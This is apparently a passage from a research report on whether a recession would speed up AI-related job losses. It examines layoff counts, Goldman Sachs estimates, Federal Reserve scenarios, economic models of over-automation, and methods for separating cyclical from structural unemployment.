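where *e* is employment growth in a quarter, *g* is GDP growth and *u* is the part that the equation does not explain. If *u* is negative, employment is growing more slowly than usual for that rate of GDP growth. For workers aged 15 to 24, *u* was strongly positive in 2022 and 2023 and has been slightly negative since late 2024. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva consider this broadly in line with the normal cycle after a period of unusually strong hiring.

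Some sectors were exceptions. Between early 2023 and early 2026, young people's employment fell by 18.6% in information and communication technology, 5.3% in professional services and 3.1% in finance. The fall in the technology sector was much larger than its output would imply. Young people's employment in industry has also recently become weaker than the business cycle would imply, which fits the German result for manufacturing. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva say there is not yet enough evidence to attribute these patterns to AI or remote work.

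Their method could miss acceleration. They estimated the normal relation between output and employment from data since 2008, a period that includes recessions in which European employers cut routine jobs. If AI now adds as much to young workers' job losses in recessions as older software did, those losses count as normal in the equation and *u* stays at zero. *u* would turn negative only if AI made employment respond more strongly to a slump than before.

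### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts announced in the United States and the reasons employers give for them. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total for November 2026 at 75,321, up from 43,994 in October. Employers cited AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the same figures. The rise in cuts attributed to AI therefore made up more than 60% of the month's total increase. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November, or 21% of all cuts in that period, and 214,218 since 2023.

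The comparison with 2025 counts against acceleration. AI-related cuts rose by 160% in the first eleven months of the year, while Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports a 41% fall in all announced cuts. These figures imply that cuts attributed to AI rose from about 55,000 to 142,000, while those attributed to everything else fell from about 1.1 million to 540,000. If firms were waiting for bad times to replace people with AI, the two should have risen together. The November figures, which cover only one month, look more like acceleration, because employers attributed a third of the cuts to market and economic conditions, and the firm's Andy Challenger named both economic conditions and reorganisation around AI as causes.

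A single large announcement can also account for much of a month's total, even if the cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble recently said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, a plan that may involve robots and conventional software as much as language models. Over the eleven months, the cuts attributed to AI average about 13,000 a month. This is within Briggs's estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs lost to AI, but the match means little because Briggs estimated a net effect on job growth, while the count covers announcements and leaves out jobs that employers never fill.

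Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. A company that hired too many people, or is losing customers, may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Companies are probably most tempted to do this when sales are weak, so if employers attribute more layoffs to AI during a recession, that would be poor evidence that AI caused them. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible standard from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast: an employer's plan should name the work that AI changes. An insurer would meet this standard by saying that software now reads its claims, but not by saying only that it is "investing in AI".

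The count can also understate AI's effect. American firms have reduced young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them, which requires no announcement. A company may also avoid mentioning AI because it fears bad publicity or a dispute with its staff. And if a recession prompts a firm to dismiss workers whom AI had already made unnecessary, the firm can truthfully give "economic conditions" as its reason, and the count then leaves out those job losses even though AI was also a cause.

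The layoff counts are therefore most useful for showing which employers say they are reorganising. In November these included consumer-goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms. The counts are a poor measure of how many jobs AI has removed, and could be too high or too low overall.

### Testing acceleration with matched data

The evidence from weak firms and countries favours acceleration only slightly. German firms with falling revenue do expect larger cuts because of AI, but these are plans at a small number of firms, and no study has yet shown that AI users cut more jobs than other firms when sales fall. Showing that requires data on sales, AI use and staffing at the same firms. With such data, researchers could estimate

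Δ*Jobs* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*AI* + *β*₂*Slump* + *β*₃(*AI* × *Slump*) + error,

where *AI* is 1 for firms that had reorganised work around AI, *Slump* is 1 for firms whose sales have fallen, and both are otherwise 0. *β*₁ is the effect of AI when sales hold up, and *β*₂ is the effect of falling sales on firms without AI. Acceleration implies that *β*₃ is negative. If the figures in the table of growing and weak sectors described firms with and without AI, *β*₁ would be 0, *β*₂ would be −3 and *β*₃ would be −4.

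Researchers would have to record AI use before sales fell, because a slump may lead firms to adopt AI. They would also need a fall in sales that AI did not cause, to exclude cases like the translation agency. They could predict each firm's sales from national or foreign demand for its industry, much as Hershbein and Kahn predicted employment in American cities, and then follow the firms into the recovery. If AI users rehire as many people as other firms do, their extra cuts were cyclical.

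ZEW already collects much of the data needed. It asks firms about revenue and headcount every quarter, and in summer 2026 it also recorded which kinds of AI they used. Following the same firms over time would show what they actually did, rather than what their managers expected. But the sample is small. The 13-point gap between declining and middle firms has a standard error of 4.6 points. If half the firms in each group used AI heavily, the gap would have a standard error of about 6.5 points among heavy users and the same among the other firms. The difference between those two gaps would have a standard error of about 9 points. The sample could then reliably detect an extra effect of AI only if it were around 26 points or more, about twice the original gap. Detecting an effect half that size would require about four times as many firms, including more than 500 with falling revenue.

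## Forecasts of AI job losses in a recession, and what they assume

No one has yet followed firms that use AI through a recession, so forecasters have to extrapolate from earlier technologies or rely on theory. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs extrapolated from earlier technologies in a note of 22 October 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Briggs concluded that automation does limited harm to workers in a healthy economy but that the harm "accelerates during cyclical slowdowns".

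### The Goldman Sachs estimates

Briggs begins by saying that the share of Americans in routine jobs was stable in expansions but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Other studies only partly support this. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine employment per head recovered after the recession that ended in 1982, and the worst losses in 2020 were in non-routine service work. The two accounts of the early 1980s are compatible if Briggs measured routine jobs as a share of all jobs. For example, if a country with 50 routine jobs and 50 others loses five routine jobs in a recession, then regains them and adds ten non-routine ones, the routine share falls from 50% to about 45% even though the number of routine jobs is back to 50.

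The rest of the note estimates what happened to workers when technology raised productivity. The fullest account of the method is by 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, a Chinese financial news report. Briggs used data on the whole economy, on industries and on 25 occupations that technology had disrupted:

| Data | Average effect | Extra effect in a weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, per 1% productivity gain | Unemployment up 0.3–0.4 points at its peak, fading after about two years; departures from jobs up 0.5–0.6 points; hiring down 0.2 points | – |
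| Industries, per 1% productivity gain | Unemployment up 0.3–0.4 points; departures up 0.6 points; hiring down 0.2 points | Unemployment up a further 0.1–0.2 points when the national rate is rising |
| 25 disrupted occupations | Employment down 25% over five years | Employment down a further 4% for each point added to national unemployment |

Goldman expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15%. Multiplying 15 by 0.6 gives the note's best-known figure, that the AI transition could displace up to 9% of workers. Multiplying 15 by 0.2 gives a further 3% drag on employment from slower hiring. Both calculations use the average effects, so the results don't depend on a recession. A recession would affect how quickly the losses arrive and might add to them.

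The 9% estimate depends heavily on the multiplier. In August 2025, Briggs and Sarah Dong assumed the same 15% productivity gain but expected AI to displace 6 to 7% of workers, with a range of 3 to 14%. Their central estimate implies a multiplier of a little over 0.4. The productivity gain is also uncertain. If it were 5%, the October method would give 3% of workers instead of 9%.

Displaced workers are also not necessarily unemployed, because departures include people who resign, and many find new work quickly. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026, Briggs described the same 9%, or 15 million people over a decade, as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions". In its earlier base case, Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by only 0.6 percentage points if firms adopted AI over ten years, and by much more if they adopted it early in that period.

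### What a rising unemployment rate adds

The extra 0.1 to 0.2 points is smaller than the headlines suggest. If AI raised productivity by 1.5% in a year, a tenth of the total gain Goldman estimates, it would normally add about 0.5 points to the unemployment rate. If unemployment was already rising that year, it would add 0.6 to 0.9 points. The difference is roughly 250,000 to 500,000 more unemployed people. A recession that added two points to the unemployment rate without any effect from AI would put 3.3 million people out of work.

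This calculation holds the productivity gain fixed, but if a recession speeds up automation, it would bring future gains forward. If firms made three years of gains in one, productivity would rise by 4.5% and unemployment by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Briggs warns that a slowdown would speed up automation and so deepen the business cycle, but the industry estimate doesn't measure how much faster firms would automate.

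A recession could produce much of the extra 0.1 to 0.2 points just by making jobs harder to find, even if firms automate no faster than before. Suppose technology displaces 100,000 people a month and each takes three months to find another job, so that 300,000 are unemployed at any time. If a recession lengthens the search to four months, the number rises to 400,000.

The timing would still matter to the workers who lost their jobs. In a Goldman note that Fortune (2026) covered in April, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels found that workers displaced by technology can take most of a decade to recover, and that those displaced in a recession do worse.

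### The 4% figure for a disrupted occupation

Briggs's occupational estimate avoids the problem of longer job searches because it counts jobs. If a recession added two points to national unemployment, a disrupted occupation that employs one million people would lose an extra 8% of its jobs (2 × 4%), or 80,000, over five years. The average disrupted occupation lost 25% anyway, which would be 250,000 jobs, so the total loss would be 330,000.

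The recession would account for about a quarter of that total. The split is rough because some of the five-year periods behind the 25% average probably included recessions. But it suggests that when technology hits an occupation hard, most of the job losses would happen even without a recession. Jaimovich and Siu found a much stronger link to recessions, placing 88% of routine job losses in and around them.

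The 4% applies only to occupations that Briggs chose because technology had reduced demand for them most. Goldman treats them as close to the worst case for the jobs AI will affect. They include file clerks, typists, telephone operators, travel agents and photo processors, who lost nearly 60% of their jobs in five years. An extra 8% loss across the whole workforce of about 167 million would be 13 million jobs, four times the rise in unemployment assumed to cause it.

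Some of the 4% is also an ordinary effect of recessions. When unemployment rises by one point, employment falls by about 1% across the economy, with or without new technology. Briggs's list includes cashiers, dispatchers and shipping clerks, and shops and hauliers need fewer of them when trade is slow. Separating the effect of technology from that of the recession would require comparing these occupations with similar ones not affected by technology.

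These occupations shrank mainly because more workers left. Departures rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 points a year, while hiring fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Briggs therefore recommends watching AI-related layoffs. In American payroll data, however, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has weakened because firms hire fewer of them, not because more of them leave. This difference may arise because AI adoption is at an early stage, since Zhao reports that only 23% of US establishments use AI in any of their regular work. But if firms keep adjusting by hiring less, they will have fewer surplus workers to dismiss when a recession comes.

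Goldman expects AI to displace more workers even without a recession. Its outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, forecasts growth of 2.4% and no recession. It expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year before AI has a larger effect in "subsequent years". Layoffs were low when the bank wrote this, with new claims for unemployment benefit averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record.

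### How AI differs from earlier automation

Most of the technologies in Briggs's sample replaced routine clerical or manual work, and many required firms to buy equipment. AI differs from them in several ways, some of which could make job losses in a recession larger and others smaller.

Firms usually rent AI, which removes one of the main obstacles to automating in a recession: raising the money up front. A company that once had to find $300,000 for a machine to replace some of its staff can now rent AI for $5,000 a month, without a loan, and stop if the experiment fails. This makes job losses more dependent on recessions, but the effect is limited because the firm still has to pay for severance and for disruption to its work. Renting also weakens the effect by letting a firm try AI on one team at a time during a boom, and by adding a bill it can cut when money is short.

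AI can also do non-routine cognitive work, such as programming and financial analysis. Past recessions destroyed fewer of these jobs, partly because demand for professional work tends to hold up better. If a firm's lawyers are still busy in a recession, the firm loses nearly as much output by reorganising their work as it would have in the boom, so it has little extra reason to do it then. Job losses in this kind of work therefore depend less on a recession.

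However, it is harder to tell whether a firm needs an analyst than whether it needs a bottling-machine operator, so more surplus professionals may keep their jobs unnoticed during a boom. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists reasons why a middle manager might keep people whose reports AI could write, including having someone to boss around and someone to share the blame. Falling profits could push senior managers to overrule such preferences. No one knows how much surplus of this kind exists, and the weaker link between professional work and the business cycle is better established.

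AI is improving so rapidly that the savings from using it can soon justify reorganising even in a boom, which makes a recession less important. If the cost of using AI for a task halves every year, it falls by 65% during an 18-month recession. Many firms would automate in those months even if their sales were growing.

Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs found that employment is falling in occupations where AI tends to replace people and rising in those where it tends to support them, with a modest net loss of jobs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that as AI does more of the core task, people spend more time checking and supervising it. If that extra work is necessary, a firm has no surplus staff to cut in a recession.

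But even a tool that supports workers can make employment more sensitive to demand. Suppose AI lets ten analysts do the work of 12.5, and their employer sells all the extra output. If sales fall back to their old level in a recession, the firm needs only eight analysts, compared with ten before AI. When sales recover, it needs ten again. These job losses are cyclical, but a researcher who counted them during the recession could mistake them for permanent losses to automation.

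Of these differences, AI's rapid improvement probably matters most, because it affects every firm that is waiting. So unless progress slows, the historical pattern likely overstates how much AI's effect on employment depends on a recession.

### If an AI investment bust causes the recession

AI progress could slow if investors stop funding it. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) describes a "double whammy" in which a collapse in AI investment causes a recession and the recession speeds up the replacement of workers. An invention can be both revolutionary and a bad investment, as American railways were before the panic of 1873.

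A bust could be large. J.P. Morgan calculated that 42 AI-related companies produced about two thirds of the gains in the S&P 500 share index since early 2024. AI companies are also borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars, and the damage from a bust depends partly on debt. The dot-com boom relied less on debt and was followed by a fairly mild recession, whereas the housing bust of 2008 caused a financial crisis. According to 赵, Goldman estimates that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits on which share prices seem to be based.

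Customers could pay lower prices after a supplier goes bankrupt. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and needs $3 billion a year from it. Of that, $2 billion repays investors and $1 billion covers electricity and staff. The company goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys the data centre for $3 billion. At the same rate of return, the new owner needs only $0.6 billion a year for investors, or $1.6 billion in total, and can charge 47% less.

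For the ten-person team in the earlier example, that discount would cut the annual cost of AI from $60,000 to $32,000. A firm that would have saved only $100,000 a year on a similar team, too little to justify reorganising even in the slump, would now save $128,000, which is enough. Cheaper AI would therefore add to the pressure from weak sales, and firms that were far from automating before the bust might do so.

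Prices might not fall, though. The new owner in this example can charge less because customers were already paying more than it costs to run the data centre. If investors have instead been covering losses for suppliers that sell below their running costs to win customers, a bust would force those suppliers to raise prices or close. The technology analyst Benedict Evans warns that competition could leave AI companies little room for profit, which is consistent with either outcome.

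If an AI supplier failed, an insurer that had built its claims process around that company's model would have to switch to another model and retest the process, and might need to rehire clerks in the meantime. Tight credit would also leave firms with less money for reorganising, as NPR acknowledges. With less investment in new models, AI would improve more slowly. Firms would then have less reason to wait for a better version, but AI would also take longer to become capable of doing some jobs.

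The cause of the bust matters more than any of this. If investors lose money because competition has made a useful technology cheap, firms can use it to replace workers, and the recession could plausibly speed up automation. If investors lose money because AI can't do enough of the work, firms may still lay people off in the recession, but they will need to rehire when demand returns.

An investment bust, whatever its cause, would also expose AI's effect on employment. According to the October note, employment growth over the previous three months in the industries most exposed to AI was about 10,000 below its long-term trend, and extra hiring for AI-related construction offset most of the gap. A bust would end that hiring and reveal the shortfall. But it would also put builders and electricians out of work, and at first they could easily outnumber the office workers who had lost their jobs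 to AI.

### The Federal Reserve's three scenarios

Kevin Warsh, chairman of the Federal Reserve, described three possible paths for the economy in a speech on 16 November 2026, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes each of them:

| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment | AI raises productivity, and both workers and owners benefit |
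| Growth with displacement | Above its long-run average | Above the level consistent with full employment | AI replaces some workers, and they struggle to find other jobs |
| AI disappoints | A slowdown, then recovery "without the productivity gains" | A "more notable" rise | Expected returns and share prices fall after heavy investment |

None of the three scenarios matches the recession-timing hypothesis, in which AI works well and firms use it to cut costs during a recession. In the second, AI displaces workers while the economy is growing quickly, the reverse of what Briggs expects. The third has a recession, but the economy recovers without productivity gains, so firms cannot have replaced many people with AI during it.

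That omission is not evidence against the hypothesis. Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said the most accurate outcome was probably one the Fed's staff had not drawn. Warsh gave no probabilities or estimates of job losses. The staff used simplified models, so each scenario mainly shows what follows from its starting assumptions about productivity, displacement and share prices.

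The scenarios also do not specify how the Fed would respond. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, notes that Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-centre construction for faster price rises and supported raising interest rates again. Higher rates could cause a recession while AI was still improving. But after an investment bust, demand for chips and electricity would fall, and the Fed could more easily cut rates to support employment.

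### When displaced workers spend less

Displaced workers are also customers, so automation on a large scale could cause a fall in demand instead of waiting for one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this with *N* identical firms that sell to the workers in their own sector. Replacing a worker saves a firm *s*, the wage *w* minus the cost of AI. It also reduces spending in the sector by

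*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*,

where *λ* is the share of income that workers spend in the sector and *η* is the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits replace. Each firm bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate *k*. The share of tasks that a firm automates, and the share that would maximise all the firms' profits together, are

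*α*(firm) = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* and *α*(joint) = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*,

as long as both lie between 0 and 1.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the sector, and other income replaces 30% of what displaced workers lose. With a wage of 100, the saving from replacing a worker, *s*, is 70, and the spending the sector loses, *ℓ*, is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. If *k* is 100 and there are very many firms, each automates 70% of its tasks, although they would all be better off if each automated 35%. Every firm can foresee this, but none gains by automating less on its own.

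The lost spending causes this result. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit in the sector, wages stay fixed and firms produce the same amount however much they automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms still automate too much when owners spend some of their profit in the sector or when wages adjust, though flexible wages delay the point at which the excess begins. The excess grows if AI also raises output. The excess disappears if *η* is 1, because displaced workers then have as much to spend as before. At *η* = 0.8, the best joint share rises from 35% to 60%, so firms automate only slightly too much.

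The model has no business cycle, and adding a simple one would not make firms automate faster in a recession. If demand from outside the sector falls, every firm's profit falls, but *s*, *ℓ* and *k* do not change, so firms automate as much as before. A recession might also make it harder for displaced workers to find jobs, lowering *η*. With two firms, reducing *η* from 0.3 to 0.1 raises *ℓ* to 45 and lowers each firm's automation from 52.5% to 47.5%, because each has more sales to lose. The model therefore supports Gopinath's claim that AI could deepen a recession, but not the claim that firms wait for a recession before automating.

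Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds the missing link. In Chen's model, the share of national income that goes to workers changes according to

change in labour share = −(direct replacement by AI) − *βπ* + *ρ*,

where *π* is the percentage by which demand falls short of what firms expected, *β* is how strongly firms respond by replacing more workers, and *ρ* is the rate at which new tasks for people appear. If demand is 5% below expectations and *β* is 0.2, the shortfall takes a further percentage point off the labour share in each period. Lower pay then reduces demand again. Chen considers this especially dangerous with AI because the best-paid fifth of Americans account for roughly 59% of consumer spending and do much of the work that AI can reach.

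In Chen's model, the labour share does not fall if new tasks appear quickly enough. If they appear more slowly, it declines to a new stable level. If AI improves faster than a certain threshold, the decline becomes self-reinforcing. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. The threshold deserves little weight because its derivation is inconsistent. A larger *β* makes a self-reinforcing decline more likely in the formula for the threshold but less likely in the proof of stability.

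The model also assumes acceleration without explaining it. A positive *β* means that firms short of customers replace more workers with AI, but *β* could be zero or negative if weak sales leave firms unable to pay for reorganising. Nobody has yet measured *β* for AI. Chen expects hiring freezes before layoffs, so a spiral could begin while unemployment claims are still low.

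## Whether a recession would reveal AI's effect or obscure it

A recession would give researchers many more firms with falling sales to study, including some that use AI heavily. But it would also give every employer a reason other than AI to cut jobs, which would make AI's effect harder to isolate. That effect might be larger than it is today, but job losses from other causes would be larger too.

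Economists have already faced a milder version of this problem. Interest rates began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release, and economists still disagree about which did more harm to workers in occupations exposed to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, blame interest rates in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). Using 238 million American job advertisements, they found that those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

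Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found similar timing in unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. When they left interest rates out of their model, AI exposure seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release. When they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, that effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation in claims. A study that ignores the business cycle can therefore attribute the cycle's effects to AI.

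In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates poorly explain the gap between exposed and other jobs, but accepted that part of the early decline in young people's employment had causes other than AI. When they controlled for changes at each firm, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. Both sides may be partly right, because insurance claims leave out most graduates who never found a first job. The two possible causes came eight months apart in this case, but they could come at the same time in a recession.

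### Why layoffs in exposed occupations would prove little

Suppose a recession begins and banks, insurers and software firms dismiss 200,000 people whose work AI can do. These employers would have dismissed many of them even without AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, a 2026 paper, calls it a central concern that occupations exposed to AI may also be more sensitive to the state of the economy. For example, AI can do much of a recruiter's work, but a firm that has stopped hiring needs fewer recruiters anyway.

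A count of layoffs can also miss AI's effect. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster. Longer job searches would be harder to interpret in a recession, when almost everyone takes longer to find work.

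### Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs

Suppose that during a recession employment falls by 6% in exposed occupations and by 3% in others. A simple difference-in-differences estimate is that AI reduced employment in the exposed occupations by 3 percentage points, but this assumes that the recession alone would have reduced employment by the same percentage in both groups.

If exposed jobs normally fall 1.5 times as much as others in a recession, they should have fallen by 1.5 × 3% = 4.5%. That leaves 1.5 percentage points to explain. In general,

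unexplained fall = fall in exposed jobs − (normal ratio × fall in other jobs).

The answer depends heavily on the ratio. In a country with 100 million jobs, 40 million of them exposed, the results would be:

| Normal ratio | Expected fall in exposed jobs | Left to explain | Jobs left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 3.6 points | 1,440,000 |
| 1.2 | 3.6% | 2.4 points | 960,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 1.5 points | 600,000 |
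| 2.0 | 6.0% | 0 | 0 |

A deeper recession increases the uncertainty. If both falls were twice as large, the gap between the estimates for ratios of 1.2 and 2 would double from 2.4 to 4.8 points. AI's effect might grow too, but a researcher who assumed so would be assuming acceleration.

Past data do not give a single normal ratio. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations in early 2020, which implies a ratio above 1. But Frank and colleagues found that the risk of claiming unemployment insurance, which is normally 20 to 80% lower in exposed occupations, became even lower relative to other occupations in 2020 and 2021, which points to a ratio below 1. Employers can stop advertising for office staff while keeping the staff they have, so a ratio based on advertisements should not be used to predict employment. The pandemic was also unusual because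 many people in exposed jobs could work from home.

A ratio from earlier recessions may also include the effects of earlier technology. Suppose clerical jobs fell by 4.5% in a past recession and other jobs by 3%, but 0.9 percentage points of the clerical decline were jobs permanently replaced by software. Without the software, the ratio of clerical to other losses would have been 1.2 instead of 1.5. A researcher who uses 1.5 as the baseline is measuring only the job losses from AI that exceed those caused by the older software.

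### A slump that begins in the technology sector

Past ratios are least reliable if the next recession starts in the industries where exposed workers are concentrated. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

The table below applies those shares, rounding the second to 2%, to two invented recessions in which AI has no effect on jobs:

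| Where the slump begins | Fall in those three sectors | Fall in other sectors | Fall in most exposed jobs | Fall in least exposed jobs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and manufacturing | 2% | 4% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 0.8 |
| Technology | 8% | 3% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 1.6 |

A researcher who took the ratio of 0.8 from the first recession would expect exposed jobs to fall by 2.5% in the second. They fall by 4.9%, so the researcher would wrongly attribute the other 2.4 percentage points to AI. A collapse in AI investment would probably cause a recession like the second.

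Comparing occupations within the same industry or firm removes much of this error, but not all of it. A firm short of customers cuts some occupations, such as recruiters, before others, even if it has never used AI.

### Separating acceleration from unmasking

A correct estimate of AI's effect during a recession would still leave open whether the recession had sped it up. Suppose employment in exposed jobs had already been falling by 1% a year relative to other jobs, and the recession lasts 18 months. The earlier trend alone would produce a gap of 1.5 points, which is all that was left to explain with a ratio of 1.5. This would be unmasking, since AI caused the losses but the recession did not hasten them. If employment in the two groups had been growing equally fast before the downturn, the same 1.5 points would be better evidence of acceleration.

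Researchers therefore need a reliable trend from before the recession. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, compares occupations with similar workforces whose exposure to AI rose by different amounts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. The fall was mostly in office support, especially customer service. Total employment in these occupations fell by about 1.9%, which could be due to chance.

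That looks like the early weakening that unmasking predicts, although AI may not be the cause. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs in these occupations, so an 8% fall among them would lower the total by about 2%, close to the estimate. The loss is too small to show clearly in the total, even though older workers do not seem to have offset it.

If a recession accelerates job cuts due to AI, the only sign beforehand may be that some firms using AI have more staff than they need. Once the recession begins, employment at those firms should fall faster than its earlier trend would predict and faster than at similar firms without AI.

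### Evidence that would arrive later

Researchers can distinguish cyclical from structural losses more confidently once demand returns, but that can take years. In the three recessions that led to jobless recoveries, employment per head began to rise only 25, 31 and 41 months after the recession started.

| Evidence | What suggests a cyclical loss | What suggests a structural loss | Likely wait |
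|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and output | Exposed jobs return as output recovers | Output recovers but exposed jobs do not | Two to three and a half years from the start of the recession |
| Recalls | Employers take back the same workers | Posts stay empty after orders return | About two months in 2020, probably longer in an ordinary recession |
| Job advertisements | Employers advertise the old jobs again | Employers advertise fewer jobs, with different tasks | Months for changes in tasks; several years to see whether higher requirements last |
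| Firms with and without AI | Both make similar cuts, or both rehire | AI users cut more and do not rehire | About a year for the cuts; longer for rehiring |

Recalls of laid-off workers would give the quickest answer, but they are mainly informative when they happen. If an insurer rehires the claims clerks it laid off, the layoffs were cyclical. If it doesn't, it may have automated their work, or it may have replaced them after they found other jobs. A better test is whether anyone fills the post. A normal recession would also provide fewer recalls to study than 2020 did, because temporary layoffs were far more common that year than they usually are.

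To detect AI's effect in job advertisements, researchers have to look beyond qualifications, because employers also raise those when applicants are plentiful. Hershbein and Kahn needed data to the end of 2015 to show that higher requirements had lasted. Researchers may be able to see a change sooner in the tasks that advertisements describe. An insurer that now wants clerks to check AI's decisions and handle disputed claims has changed the job, but one that only asks for a degree may not have. According to research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI also makes advertisements less reliable, because it can lead employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling.

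Comparing firms with equal sales losses is the most direct test, but firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public companies with more employees and higher revenue per worker were more likely to adopt OpenAI's business products. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were already hiring more workers each month before Copilot existed.

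Faster hiring before a recession can lead to larger cuts during it. Suppose a firm that uses AI grows from 100 employees to 120 before a recession, while a similar firm without AI grows from 100 to 110. In the recession, both lose the same share of their sales and return to 100 employees. The firm with AI has cut 17% of its staff and the other firm 9%, even if AI replaced nobody.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* offers a way around this problem. Firms could adopt Copilot more easily when their existing GitHub contracts came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed. The dates therefore affected when a firm adopted Copilot but should have been unrelated to its hiring plans. The same method could compare firms in a recession if the recession begins while some are still waiting for a review. Once nearly all firms have adopted AI, the method will measure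 only the effect of having used it for longer.

### Data to collect before a recession

Most of these tests require records of which employers used AI before sales fell, and a firm asked during a slump may misremember when it reorganised. Researchers need to know when each firm began using AI, what it uses AI for and whether it has redesigned jobs. They then need to link this information to the firm's sales and to monthly payroll records showing each worker's occupation, age and hiring date.

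No American data source that researchers commonly use provides all of this. ADP's payroll records don't identify firms by name, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no job title for about 30% of their sample before they filled some of the gaps from workers' other records. The Current Population Survey records occupations, but its sample is too small to study narrow age groups by AI exposure, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

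Among official sources, the Census Bureau comes closest to having the data needed to detect AI's effect in a recession, because its researchers have already combined its fortnightly survey with data on firms' employment. But the survey's regular question covers only whether a firm uses AI, so an insurer that has bought a few licences gives the same answer as one that has rebuilt its claims department. The Bureau could add a question about redesigned jobs now, keep its wording fixed and follow the same firms into a recession. It could use the linked Danish records that Humlum and Vestergaard studied as a model.

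Without such data, researchers have to infer adoption from indirect measures, which can be very inaccurate. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) tested two measures of how much each sector used AI before 2022. The share of firms using AI closely predicted which sectors would use it in 2025–26, with a correlation of 0.89. The share of employees working at such firms was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.32, and was more closely related to the use of robots. Even the better measure could not separate AI from digital technology in general.

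Researchers should also publish the normal ratio they will use, with a range, before a recession begins. Otherwise they can pick a ratio after seeing the job losses. In the example, 960,000 losses are unexplained if the normal ratio is 1.2, and none are if it is 2.

### Choosing a policy before the cause is known

Governments and central banks cannot wait three years to learn why people lost their jobs. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) said policymakers might struggle to tell structural from cyclical changes in real time. Lower interest rates can help with cyclical job losses, because customers spend more and employers rehire, but they cannot restore a job that the employer no longer needs anyone to do.

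Policymakers who mistake structural job losses for cyclical ones, or the reverse, may choose the wrong remedy. Cook (2026) warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that if the Federal Reserve treats structural losses as cyclical, it may raise inflation without bringing the jobs back. Cook suggested that education and workforce policies might work better. If the government treats cyclical losses as structural, it may spend money training clerks for new occupations when their old employers would soon have rehired them. Iscenko and Curto Millet also warn that blaming AI for young workers' difficulties could lead to remedies that are too narrow.

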